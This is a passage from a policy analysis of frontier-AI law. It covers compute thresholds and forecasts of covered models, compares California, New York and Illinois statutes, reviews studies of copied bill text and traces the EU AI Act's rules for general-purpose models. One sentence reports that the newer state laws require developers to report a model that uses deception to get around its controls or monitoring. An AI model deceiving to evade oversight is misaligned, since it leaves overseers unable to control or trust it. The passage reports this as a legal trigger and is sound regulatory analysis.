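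Kumar and Manning then divided the training share among models of different sizes. From 2017 to 2023, models ten times as large had together received roughly eight to thirteen times as much computation, and they assumed that this would continue. They also had to guess how much of each year's total would go to the largest model, so they ran the forecast many times with different shares, starting from a range of 5% to 50%.

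| Threshold | Count in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 (EU) | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 (US) | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

The medians imply a more than fivefold rise in the number of models above the EU's threshold, and a fortyfold rise in the number above the American one, in under four years. Neither figure translates directly into a number of regulated models because, for example, some models will be available only in China, and companies that modify someone else's model may acquire duties of their own. The dataset includes only notable models, so it probably misses some less prominent ones, and the forecast for models well behind the frontier is more likely to be too low than too high.

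Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold, set at one tenth of the largest training run so far. It would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028. A regulator with a fixed staff would find that much easier to handle. But a model could fall out of the rules without becoming any safer, because a competitor had trained a bigger one.

### Three technical objections

Thresholds are based on the assumption that ability comes from training. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason through a problem before answering, which does better on many tasks when it has longer to think. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell outside SB 1047's definition. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times as much computation on each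 answer can usually replace about 99% of the training computation. By that estimate, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using one trained with 10^24, which is below both thresholds. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviewed thresholds in the EU, the US and the UK and found that none dealt with computation at run time.

Caputo (2025) went further and argued that the era of improving models mainly through ever-larger training runs was ending, and with it the basis for these rules. That was premature, since the first two models above 10^26 appeared within months. Longer thinking also adds to the developer's cost for every answer, whereas training is paid for once, and this limits what a company can offer to millions of users. The limit is less reassuring for weapons risks, since someone planning an attack may need only a few very good answers.

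The computing power needed to train a model with a given ability also keeps falling. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) estimates that algorithms improve by around 400% a year. If that means a fivefold gain, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 2 × 10^25 in a year and 4 × 10^24 in two, which is below even the EU's threshold. Meanwhile, growing budgets push ordinary models over any fixed threshold.

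The usual response is to keep adjusting the threshold or to add a condition, such as SB 1047's minimum training cost. Both help keep ordinary models from being covered, but they do little to cover small models that now match older frontier models. A minimum cost excludes slightly more of these small models.

Pistillo and Villalobos worried that a company could train a model with just under 10^26 operations and then improve it through fine-tuning, because Executive Order 14110 did not make clear whether the extra computation counted. They proposed counting it once it exceeded 15% of the original training computation. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tuned with another 2 × 10^25, about 22% more, would then exceed the threshold. The House texts, like SB 53, count all later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer.

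Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, is harder to deal with. Pistillo and Villalobos think it can cut the computation needed by up to ten times. Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask whether failed training runs should count, and whether the computation used to produce artificial training data should. They ask, too, whether a model is covered if it is built from a much more efficient design that a covered model invented. Lawmakers could settle each of these questions, but different states might settle them differently. The answers would also be hard to enforce because governments rely on developers' own figures and have no independent way to check them, as Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

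These objections are good reasons not to treat a threshold as a measure of danger. They are weaker when a threshold is used to decide who must answer questions, which is roughly what the 2023 order did. A crude threshold may be good enough for that purpose, as long as the most capable models usually exceed it.

### Regulating the developer instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate companies than models. Their sample wording covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development for advanced, general AI in the past calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The duties would extend to all of the company's frontier AI work, including its small models and those it never releases.

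Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with banking and medicine. Regulators approve drugs one at a time because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. They supervise the whole bank because its products can suddenly become risky if it is badly run. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a frontier developer is more like the bank. A thief might steal a secret new training method, or an employee might sabotage the safety systems, and regulators couldn't detect either problem from the properties of any one model. A developer might also run hundreds of small models together, each far below any threshold. Companies also change more slowly than models, so legislators would need to revise a rule for companies less often.

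The proposal handles o1-mini well but not dangerous models that can be trained cheaply. If a small company could produce one for $20 million, neither a $1 billion test nor a 10^26 test would cover it. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this limit partly to spare start-ups, and because they expect the serious risks to appear first at the largest developers. Spending also needs a definition, and a company might try to move some of it to a subsidiary. The FRONTIER Act addresses both problems by listing the activities that qualify, from training to security, and by counting affiliates' spending.

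In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Franklin praises the bill for tying coverage to investment in research and development. The bill's lower spending figure is the same $1 billion that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested, but it is measured over three years instead of one, which makes it much easier to reach. The sponsors did not adopt the main idea of that proposal, however. A company counts as a large developer only if it has also trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A company that spent $2 billion on smaller models would have no duties under the bill. This is an example of layering, because the bill adds a test of company size to the existing computing-power threshold.

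### Who can change the numbers

| Text | Who can change the number, and how |
|---|---|
| Executive order 14110 | The Secretary of Commerce had to replace the interim number and then update the conditions regularly |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission can amend it by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, as technology changes |
| SB 1047 | A state agency would have updated it from January 2027 |
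| SB 53 | Officials reassess the definition annually, but only the legislature can change it |
| FRONTIER Act | A Commerce Department official could raise the threshold but not lower it, and would have to review it at least every two years |

Neither the Commerce Department nor the Commission has changed its threshold. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically. The Act has no formula for automatic updates, so the threshold stays at 10^25 until the Commission changes it.

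The one-way rule in the FRONTIER Act is odd. The official would have to consider advances in algorithms and hardware when deciding which models present catastrophic risk. Better hardware may justify a higher threshold, because more companies can afford large training runs that pose no special danger. Better algorithms can justify a lower one, since they let developers reach a dangerous ability with less computation, but Congress would have to pass another law to lower it.

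The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, expects the definitions to diverge. It wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a capability-based definition that could change as models do.

### Applying the five tests

There is good evidence that later US texts descend from the 2023 order, because its unusual phrase "integer or floating-point operations" recurs in SB 1047, SB 53 and both House texts. But neither House text includes the order's separate threshold of 10^23 operations for biological data, although both list biological weapons among the catastrophic risks.

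There is much less evidence of influence between the United States and the EU. EU negotiators reached their deal less than six weeks after the order, and their threshold used a different exponent and didn't mention integer operations. Researchers had been publicly discussing the regulation of frontier models since at least July 2023, so officials on both sides may have listened to the same people. That would explain why both chose computation and a round power of ten, but it is a guess. South Korea could draw on both numbers and chose 10^26, which may reflect American influence or just a preference for regulating fewer companies.

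Feasible alternatives to computing-power thresholds existed. SB 1047's drafters included a benchmark comparison in the bill and later removed it, the 2023 order contained a definition based on capabilities, and Ball and Ramakrishnan published usable wording for a spending test a year before the FRONTIER Act.

Legislators have also continued to use the number since the order was revoked and a governor who had questioned this kind of test vetoed a bill containing it. A Republican now sponsors a House bill that includes it.

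The case for lock-in is weakest on the difficulty of switching. Changing the threshold's exponent takes one line in a bill, and no developer has built anything that works only at 10^26. A lower threshold would matter to companies with models between 10^25 and 10^26, since in April 2025 a move to 10^25 would have raised the number of covered models from 2 to about 30. But those companies would object to new duties under any wording. Matching other laws has some benefit, because developers would rather not be classed as "frontier" in New York but not in California. The FRONTIER Act would remove that benefit by overriding the states' closely related rules on catastrophic risk, yet its sponsors kept 10^26 when they were free to choose any number.

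Many governments starting today would probably choose some compute threshold even if they had never seen an earlier one, though not necessarily 10^26. The Trump administration came close to a fresh start in June 2026 and chose tests of cyber ability, but its order sets up a voluntary scheme. When a law carries penalties of up to $1 million a day, companies need to be able to check for themselves whether they cross the line before they start training, and it is still hard to find a better measure for that than computation.

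In 2023, the threshold of 10^26 operations was meant for models that nobody had yet built. Developers passed it by early 2025, so it now describes the current generation, and a drafter with the same aim today would have to choose a higher number. American laws still use 10^26 most likely because drafters copied a familiar number that was convenient and drew few objections. If so, the 2023 threshold influenced later laws more by giving drafters a default than by making it hard to choose another number.

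## Bills compared: what US state frontier-AI laws took from earlier proposals

The threshold of 10^26 operations determines which developers a law covers, while other provisions set their duties. Many of the duties in California, New York and Illinois's laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models had already appeared in SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and its successor, SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a heavily rewritten version in March 2026. Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026).

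### The duties compared

| Duty | SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | SB 53, California (2025) | RAISE Act, New York (as amended in 2026) | SB 315, Illinois (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety document | A safety and security protocol, in place before training | A published safety framework | A published safety framework | A published safety framework, from 2028 |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | As in New York |
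| Whistleblower protection | Yes, including some contractors | Yes | No | Yes |
| Outside audit | Every year | Optional | Optional | Every year from 2028 |
| Shutdown capability | Yes | No | No | No |
| Grounds for a fine | Lack of reasonable care that leads to critical harm | Non-compliance, up to $1 million | Missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents or breach of the developer's own framework; up to $1 million, then $3 million | As in New York, plus failure to have an audit |

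The three enacted laws impose their heavier duties only on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. In New York and Illinois, smaller frontier developers still have to report incidents and publish some basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses.

SB 1047 was much stricter about what had to happen before training began. It required protection against theft and misuse, a way to shut the model down completely, and a written safety protocol, according to Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine texts on frontier AI by the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that the bill placed duties on auditors and on the operators of large computing clusters, who would have had to identify their customers. Experts told CSIS that even strong European supporters of AI safety would have thought SB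 1047 too burdensome at the time.

The shutdown requirement was among the bill's most controversial provisions. None of the bill's successors in California, New York or Illinois includes it or the duties on computing clusters.

SB 1047's "safety and security protocol" survived as the "frontier AI framework", which a large developer must write, follow and publish. New York and Illinois list the same ten topics for it, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using a model internally. The developer still chooses its own danger thresholds and safeguards. New York requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, whereas Illinois only requires it to describe how it "approaches" them.

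SB 1047 and its successors also punish different things. *Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger thezvi, explains that California's attorney general could have fined a developer whose failure to take reasonable care caused or materially enabled critical harm. Without such harm, the attorney general could only have asked a court to order the developer to change its conduct. In New York and Illinois, a large developer can face a fine for breaking its own framework even if nobody is hurt.

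If a developer's framework promises two weeks of expert testing to see whether a model can help make biological weapons, but the company stops after two days, New York's attorney general can seek a fine straight away. If the framework had promised only two days, the company would not be in breach, even if a terrorist later used the model. Under SB 1047, a court could have asked whether two days was reasonable. The newer laws are therefore weaker on the standard of care but let the state act sooner. Neither New York's law nor Illinois's gives victims a new right to sue, but both leave other legal duties in place, so victims can still sue under ordinary law.

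New York and Illinois returned to SB 1047's 72-hour deadline for incident reports after California had moved to 15 days. (CSIS groups Illinois with California on this point, but the text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives 72 hours.) But the duty to report is narrower than in SB 1047. That bill's list of incidents included the theft or escape of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and critical failures of safety controls. In New York and Illinois, unauthorised access to the weights, including theft, counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury.

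Under the newer laws, a developer must report a model that uses deception to get around its controls or monitoring, even if no one is injured. This applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Lawmakers also narrowed the definition of catastrophe. SB 1047 covered damage of $500 million or more, while the newer laws cover a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. California legislators lowered the casualty threshold from 100 in an earlier version of SB 53 to 50 in the final text, and New York and Illinois also used 50.

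New York's legislators removed whistleblower protection from the RAISE Act, which CSIS calls a missed opportunity because such protection costs little and gives early warning. Illinois included it, so a frontier developer there may not punish a covered employee who warns the state or a superior about a catastrophic danger. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for such warnings and send monthly updates on the investigation. Covered employees are only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer on another team has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

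Outside audits are the clearest case of a requirement that legislators dropped and then revived. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists annual audits among SB 1047's requirements in its entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). CSIS reports that in July 2025 California legislators added to SB 53 a requirement to hire outside evaluators, then removed it. A similar requirement in New York's bill met fierce opposition and is absent from the signed text.

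Illinois kept its audit requirement. From 2028, large developers must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the findings. The auditor gets unredacted access to the necessary material, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, including its duty to follow its own framework. The auditor does not have to test the model independently, so an audit could confirm that a company followed its framework even if the framework was poor.

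The fines are small for companies of this size. BillTrack50 lists California's maximum as $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer just above the $500 million threshold and a far smaller share for the largest developers. In New York and Illinois, fines for later violations can reach $3 million.

### How the vetoed bill influenced its successors

In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models. He warned of "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous or more so.

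SB 53 barely addresses this objection. It uses the same computing threshold as SB 1047, and its heavier duties depend on a developer's revenue. An earlier version would have required California's attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers might pose a catastrophic risk, but legislators dropped that requirement too. Newsom therefore signed a bill with much the same weakness he had criticised, but with lighter duties. How heavy the duties were probably mattered to him at least as much as the reason he gave for the veto.

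The veto also started the process that led to SB 53, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) traces to the expert group that Newsom convened after the veto. In June 2025 the group's report, by Bommasani and colleagues, recommended transparency, outside evaluation and protection for whistleblowers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) finds key elements of that report in SB 53, and the legislature cites the report in the law's findings. Because Newsom had requested the report, it was an obvious starting point for legislators who wanted his signature.

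Wiener also kept parts of SB 1047 that had little to do with the dispute. Both bills provided for CalCompute, a publicly owned computing cluster for research, although SB 53 only creates a group to plan it. According to a California Senate floor analysis, three advocacy groups were the source of SB 53: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The state Senate had passed the bill by 37 votes to 0.

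CSIS attributes the similarities between frontier-AI rules in different places partly to the people who worked on them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio campaigned for SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Rishi Bommasani helped write the California report and vice-chaired another of the code's working groups. Lawmakers in different states coordinated their bills, and many of the same companies and advocacy groups commented on them. These discussions could have produced similar rules even if nobody had copied text from SB 1047.

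Some legislators copied sentences from earlier bills. The first finding in the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) states that California is "leading the world" in AI, thanks partly to its "remarkable public and private universities". The amended RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate (2026), opens with nearly the same sentence, with New York in place of California.

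Another shared sentence comes from SB 53. In AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), it follows a promise of greater openness with a warning that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". New York's version differs only in joining the two with "and" instead of "but".

New York is the best case for tracing one state law's influence on another, because its legislature had already passed a different text in June 2025 that was closer to SB 1047. That text covered models that had taken more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train, with a separate category for models trained on a stronger model's outputs at a cost of at least $5 million. CSIS thinks lawmakers added that category because of DeepSeek-R1, a cheap but capable Chinese model released in January 2025.

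Hochul signed the RAISE Act only after an agreement to change it. In a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The amendment replaced the whole article that the act had added to state law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that much of the new article came from California.

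New York's legislature passed its bill about three months before California's passed SB 53, but Newsom signed first, and California's text became the model. SB 1047 was the first of these frontier bills, and New York's original text was the first to pass after the veto, but neither became the standard. This fits the finding about statutes for limited liability companies, where states converged without simply following the first version.

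New York also added provisions of its own. Large developers must register, disclose who owns them and help pay for an office that administers the law. The office can make rules and may consider further reporting requirements. It sits in the Department of Financial Services, which is better known for supervising banks and insurers. SB 1047 had at one stage included a regulatory board, so New York revived the idea of a dedicated regulator.

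Illinois drew on both California's and New York's laws. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) calls SB 315 "modeled after similar laws in California and New York", and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says the same. A shared drafting error also suggests that Illinois copied from New York, since independent drafters are much less likely to make the same mistake than to choose the same sensible rule. New York sets penalties for anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without registering, but its law defines only "frontier model" and "large frontier developer". The Illinois bill contains the same undefined phrase in the same place.

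Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws now form a de facto national standard, because the developers of the most advanced models will operate in all three states. Such a standard gives a fourth state a reason to use the same definitions, but that state can still add duties, as Illinois did with its audit. All three states let developers meet some duties by following an equivalent federal standard. To protect its audit from future federal changes, Illinois accepts such a standard only if it requires audits at least as strict as the state's own.

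Critics warn that states copying a new law quickly may copy its mistakes before anyone has found them. R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion* describes a California rule that required large online platforms to label AI-generated content. Governor Newsom asked legislators to fix the rule before it took effect, but by then the idea had reached New York, Florida and Virginia.

### Searching 1,804 bills for shared sentences

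A close reading of four texts cannot show how common copying is. In *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2025) tried to measure it with software. The project was a collaboration between Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns on AI legislation.

Pham and colleagues collected state and federal bills introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025, using a long list of terms such as "artificial intelligence", "deep fake" and "facial recognition". They removed budget bills and bills that mentioned AI only in passing. This left 1,804 bills, of which 1,564 came from the states and Washington, D.C., and 240 from Congress. New York had the most, with 176. The bills covered subjects ranging from schools to election deepfakes, and roughly 30% set up task forces.

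They then compared these bills with three model bills, templates that outside groups write for legislators to adapt. One reportedly came from Workday, a human resources software company. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law published another in December 2023. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that drafts state legislation, finished the third in August 2024.

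The software split each text into sentences and ignored those shorter than ten words. It scored each pair of sentences by the number of characters it would have to delete and insert to turn one into the other, as a share of their combined length. For example, the sentence about "due care" has 252 characters in both the California and New York laws. Turning California's version into New York's takes four deletions and four insertions, because "but" becomes "and" and "Legislature" loses its capital letter. Those 8 edits are 1.6% of the combined 504 characters, so the two sentences are about 98% alike.

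Pham and colleagues used a variant of this score that can also match a sentence to part of a longer one. They called a bill "highly similar" to a model if at least ten of the model's sentences scored 80% or more.

| Model bill | Similar bills in 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

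At most 25 of the 1,804 bills, or about 1.4%, were therefore highly similar to one of these models. The closest match Pham and colleagues describe was the federal Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2024, which followed the Lawyers' Committee model almost sentence by sentence but left out its data security section. Both the Lawyers' Committee and the ACLU had endorsed that bill.

The Workday model appeared only in state bills. Journalists at The Record had identified six of them in 2024, and the software found nearly the same set, excluding a Connecticut bill that failed the ten-sentence test and adding one from Oklahoma. Pham and colleagues suggest that the press coverage and opposition from advocates may have contributed to the fall in 2025, but the 2025 count covers less than four months, and one bill is too few to establish a trend.

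The test misses some borrowing. A legislature that copied only the definition of a frontier model would not reach the ten-sentence threshold. Pham and colleagues also cut 245 long bills down to the passages around their search terms, leaving an average of 23% of the text, and may have removed some copied sentences before the comparison. Because they searched for only three models, their totals do not measure how often legislatures copied from one another.

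*Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, a conference paper from April 2026, examines more than 600 state bills from 2017 to 2025. It reports that copying between states was rare and mostly involved definitions, while repetition within a state was common. Kim's 2025 doctoral dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, found similar patterns in a collection of the same size and period. Legislators often reintroduced a bill in a later session or introduced near-duplicates in the same session. Kim attributes much of the similarity to legislative routine and political signalling, and reports only limited reuse of another state's text from an earlier session.

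The frontier bills contain examples of this repetition. New York's RAISE Act had different numbers in the Senate and the Assembly, so a computer would count it as two similar bills. A separate Illinois House bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, combined a frontier safety plan, whistleblower protection and outside audits with rules for chatbots.

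### Rare among bills, common among frontier laws

The large studies suggest that states seldom copy one another's AI bills, yet three states have frontier laws with much the same text. The findings differ mostly because the large studies include many bills on unrelated subjects, such as facial recognition in policing and AI lessons in schools, which are unlikely to share sentences. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 all cover one narrow subject, and two of them openly follow an earlier one.

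Average similarity can easily miss a cluster of copied laws in a collection of this size. Six hundred bills form 179,700 pairs. If 12 of the bills were near-copies of one another, they would account for only 66 pairs, or about 1 in 2,700, and would hardly change the average, even if they were the bills that mattered most.

Most bills also never become law. The GW Regulatory Studies Center counts more than 1,200 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025 and almost 150 enacted. A state that wants its law to match another's will usually copy one that has passed, so a study of all introduced bills mostly covers texts that few people had reason to copy.

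Pham and colleagues stopped collecting bills in April 2025, and Kim's dissertation dates from August 2025. Both dates fall before Newsom signed SB 53 and before New York and Illinois borrowed from it. The same methods might find more copying between states, at least among frontier bills, in a collection that ran to the end of 2026.

Counting shared text can also understate the influence of a policy and overstate the importance of a phrase. A person can see that SB 1047's "safety and security protocol" and SB 53's "frontier AI framework" do a similar job, but software that matches sentences would probably miss this. It would, however, find New York's borrowed praise for its universities, which has no legal effect.

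### What shared wording can show about cause

Two texts with many sentences in common almost certainly have a common origin, but the overlap does not show which came first. Pham and colleagues point out that nobody outside the process knows whether or when Workday gave its template to legislators. The similar bills from 2023 may have come from the template, or Workday may have based the template on some of them. The order is also unclear for the Lawyers' Committee model. The group published it in December 2023, so the four similar bills from that year may have been sources for it, or their sponsors may have seen an early draft.

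Researchers can narrow down a law's likely sources by comparing its text with several candidates. Jansa, a political scientist, used text similarity to separate states that imitated other states from states that imitated an interest group's model bill. But if an earlier state had already copied the model bill, a later law may be equally close to both, and only drafts, e-mails or interviews can show which one its writers used.

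Even proof that a bill copied an earlier law does not show that the earlier law changed the outcome. Legislators may decide what they want before a drafter looks for wording, in which case the older text saves little more than drafting time. New York's rewrite is stronger evidence than a similarity score because the versions before and after it both exist, and the governor gave a reason for the change. Without California's law, Hochul might still have demanded amendments, but New York would probably not have ended up with the same ten topics in the same words.

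State laws would probably have required safety frameworks even if Wiener had never introduced SB 1047. CSIS compared nine texts and found that all of them included a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk reduction. Those texts include the EU's code of practice and the promises that AI companies made in Seoul in May 2024, while SB 1047 was still before California's legislature. By the time New York passed its amendments, legislators could write that the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily. The influence of the earlier bills is easier to see in details that could plausibly have been different, such as the limit of 50 people, the $500 million revenue line and the 72-hour deadline.

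## A legislative history: general-purpose AI in the EU AI Act

American state legislators wrote new bills for frontier models, borrowing from older bills, whereas EU legislators had to fit their rules for general-purpose models into a draft that the European Commission had designed for a different kind of AI. The Commission proposes EU laws. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Parliament each decide on amendments, and negotiators for all three then work out a common text in meetings called trilogues. ChatGPT came out just after the governments had agreed on their amendments and before Parliament had agreed on its own, so comparing the two sets of amendments gives a rough idea of what the chatbot changed.

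### The proposal of April 2021

The Commission modelled its proposal on EU product-safety law, under which a manufacturer states what a product is for, checks that it is safe for that purpose before selling it, and watches for problems afterwards. The Commission therefore sorted AI systems by their use. It proposed banning a few uses, such as social scoring, and attaching most duties to "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with a chatbot, and most other systems would be subject to no new duties.

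*General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) traces this design to a Commission white paper of February 2020 and to the controversies of the years before it. In one of these, journalists found that COMPAS, a statistical tool for predicting whether defendants would reoffend, was biased against Black defendants. Such harm comes from particular data in a particular setting, so rules for particular uses make sense. But OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model with no particular purpose, in June 2020, ten months before the proposal. Boine and Rolnick call the Commission's decision to keep the white paper's approach "an illustration of path dependence in the law".

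Suppose an ambulance service wants to use a general-purpose model to rank emergency calls, which is a high-risk use. The proposal required training data suited to the people who would be calling, and risk management from the design stage onwards. The model's developer could not have met these requirements because it did not know about the ambulance service, and the ambulance service did not have the training data. Boine and Rolnick expected such users to break the law, give up on these models, or attempt retraining that few public bodies could afford.

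In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Uuk (2026) recalls that the Future of Life Institute, the advocacy group where Uuk works, raised the gap in a public consultation as early as August 2021.

### What the governments agreed before ChatGPT

Slovenia, which held the Council's six-month rotating presidency in late 2021, made the first attempt to deal with general-purpose AI. According to its progress report, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), any company that marketed a general-purpose system for a specific purpose it had chosen would count as the provider. The duties would therefore have fallen on the ambulance service's supplier and not on the model's developer. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) quotes the reasoning that a general-purpose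 system had no "intended purpose" in the sense of the law. As Uuk notes, the Slovenian text was the earliest hint that general-purpose AI might need separate treatment, though the treatment it proposed was an exemption.

France reversed this in May 2022. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) describes new articles for general-purpose systems that someone might put to a high-risk use. Their developers would have to manage risks, check their data and document their systems, much as the makers of high-risk systems would. Boine and Rolnick point out a large loophole that would let a developer avoid these duties by ruling out high-risk uses in its instructions.

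The Czech presidency then postponed the details. Under its compromise, the Commission would hold a consultation and study the likely effects before deciding how the high-risk duties should apply to general-purpose systems. It would set this out in an implementing act, a form of secondary legislation that gives the member states a say. Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* notes that earlier Czech drafts already contained this plan. Ministers formally adopted the text on 6 December 2022, six days after the launch of ChatGPT, but the governments had agreed on it five days before the launch, so it was not a response to the chatbot.

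By then the governments had accepted that developers of general-purpose systems should carry some responsibility, but they had not decided what those developers would have to do. They were still thinking about high-risk uses rather than dangers in the model itself.

### Parliament turns to the model

Parliament's amendments, adopted on 14 June 2023, included separate rules for foundation models, the models on which AI systems can be built. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines a model, GPT-3.5 at launch, with a text box, filters and other software. The member states' governments had wanted to regulate systems that might have a high-risk use. Parliament instead put duties on the model's developer, regardless of how the model was later used.

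Developers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, with help from independent experts. They would also have to check their data for bias, limit energy use, write instructions for companies that built on the model, and register it in an EU database. Developers of generative models would have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. The law itself would set out all these duties, so the Commission would not have to adapt them first.

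Some of these duties went beyond what anyone could do. Parliament wanted an appropriate level of predictability, for example, but Boine and Rolnick explain that nobody can test a general-purpose model on every possible input in every context. They argue that lawmakers should set such requirements anyway, and that companies should hold back products until they can meet them.

Parliament would probably have added something on general-purpose AI without ChatGPT, since the gap was well known and the governments already had a text. Uuk claims that the chatbot made the problem "politically impossible to ignore", which fits the shift from duties that might be added later to duties written into the law itself. ChatGPT is a less plausible explanation for the decision to regulate models rather than systems, because researchers had introduced the term "foundation model" in August 2021 and were already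 discussing these models as a separate category.

### The compromise of December 2023

In the trilogues that autumn, the Spanish presidency at first made progress with a tiered scheme, with stricter duties for more powerful models. France, Germany and Italy then opposed it. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed this to pressure from AI companies in the three countries and called it a U-turn that could jeopardise the whole Act. According to Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*, the three governments circulated a paper calling for "mandatory self-regulation" through a code of conduct, under which companies would publish technical sheets about their models. The law itself would cover general-purpose systems and their uses. This was less of a U-turn than it seemed, because the 2022 position had also concerned systems and uses.

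On 28 November the Spanish presidency sent the member states a compromise, set out in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It kept binding duties on models, as Parliament wanted, but described them as "very limited". It also let companies use codes of practice to show that they complied, which neither the Council nor Parliament had proposed before. A new AI Office inside the Commission would enforce the rules for models, whereas Parliament had relied on national authorities.

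The draft set the threshold for systemic risk at 10^26 operations, the same figure as in President Biden's executive order of four weeks earlier. The threshold had fallen to 10^25 by the time negotiators reached a deal on 8 December. The presidency gave no source for its number, but the match makes American influence on the EU's threshold more likely than it would seem from the final figures alone. The draft's second test, availability to at least 10,000 business users in the EU, remained as one criterion for designating models.

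| Duty | Parliament, June 2023 | Presidency draft, November 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, and information for companies that build on the model | All foundation models | All general-purpose models | All general-purpose models, except free and open-source ones without systemic risk |
| Copyright | A summary of copyrighted training data, for generative models | A copyright policy and a summary of training data, for all models | As in the draft, including for open-source models |
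| Testing the model | All, with independent experts | All | Only models with systemic risk, including adversarial testing |
| Assessing and reducing risks | All | Only models with systemic risk | Only models with systemic risk |
| Cybersecurity | All | Only models with systemic risk | Only models with systemic risk |
| Reporting serious incidents | No specific duty | Only models with systemic risk | Only models with systemic risk |

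Most of Parliament's demands therefore survived, but for far fewer companies. The developer of an ordinary general-purpose model has to keep records, inform its business customers and respect copyright, but it does not have to look for dangers. The three governments got their code in an altered form, but not the voluntary system they had asked for, since the duties are binding and the Commission can impose fines.

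### The Code of Practice

The Act states the duties in general terms. For example, it requires a developer to assess and reduce systemic risks but does not specify which tests to run or how often. Those details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline.

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code, including Bengio and Bommasani, who had also taken part in the Californian debates. The AI Office chose them for their expertise and did not pay them, and most worked at institutions outside the EU. Nearly a thousand people from companies, universities and advocacy groups commented on successive drafts. Model developers also had their own workshops with the experts, which other participants resented. This special access was arguably justified, since only the developers would have to follow the Code,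 but it also gave them more chances to argue for lighter rules.

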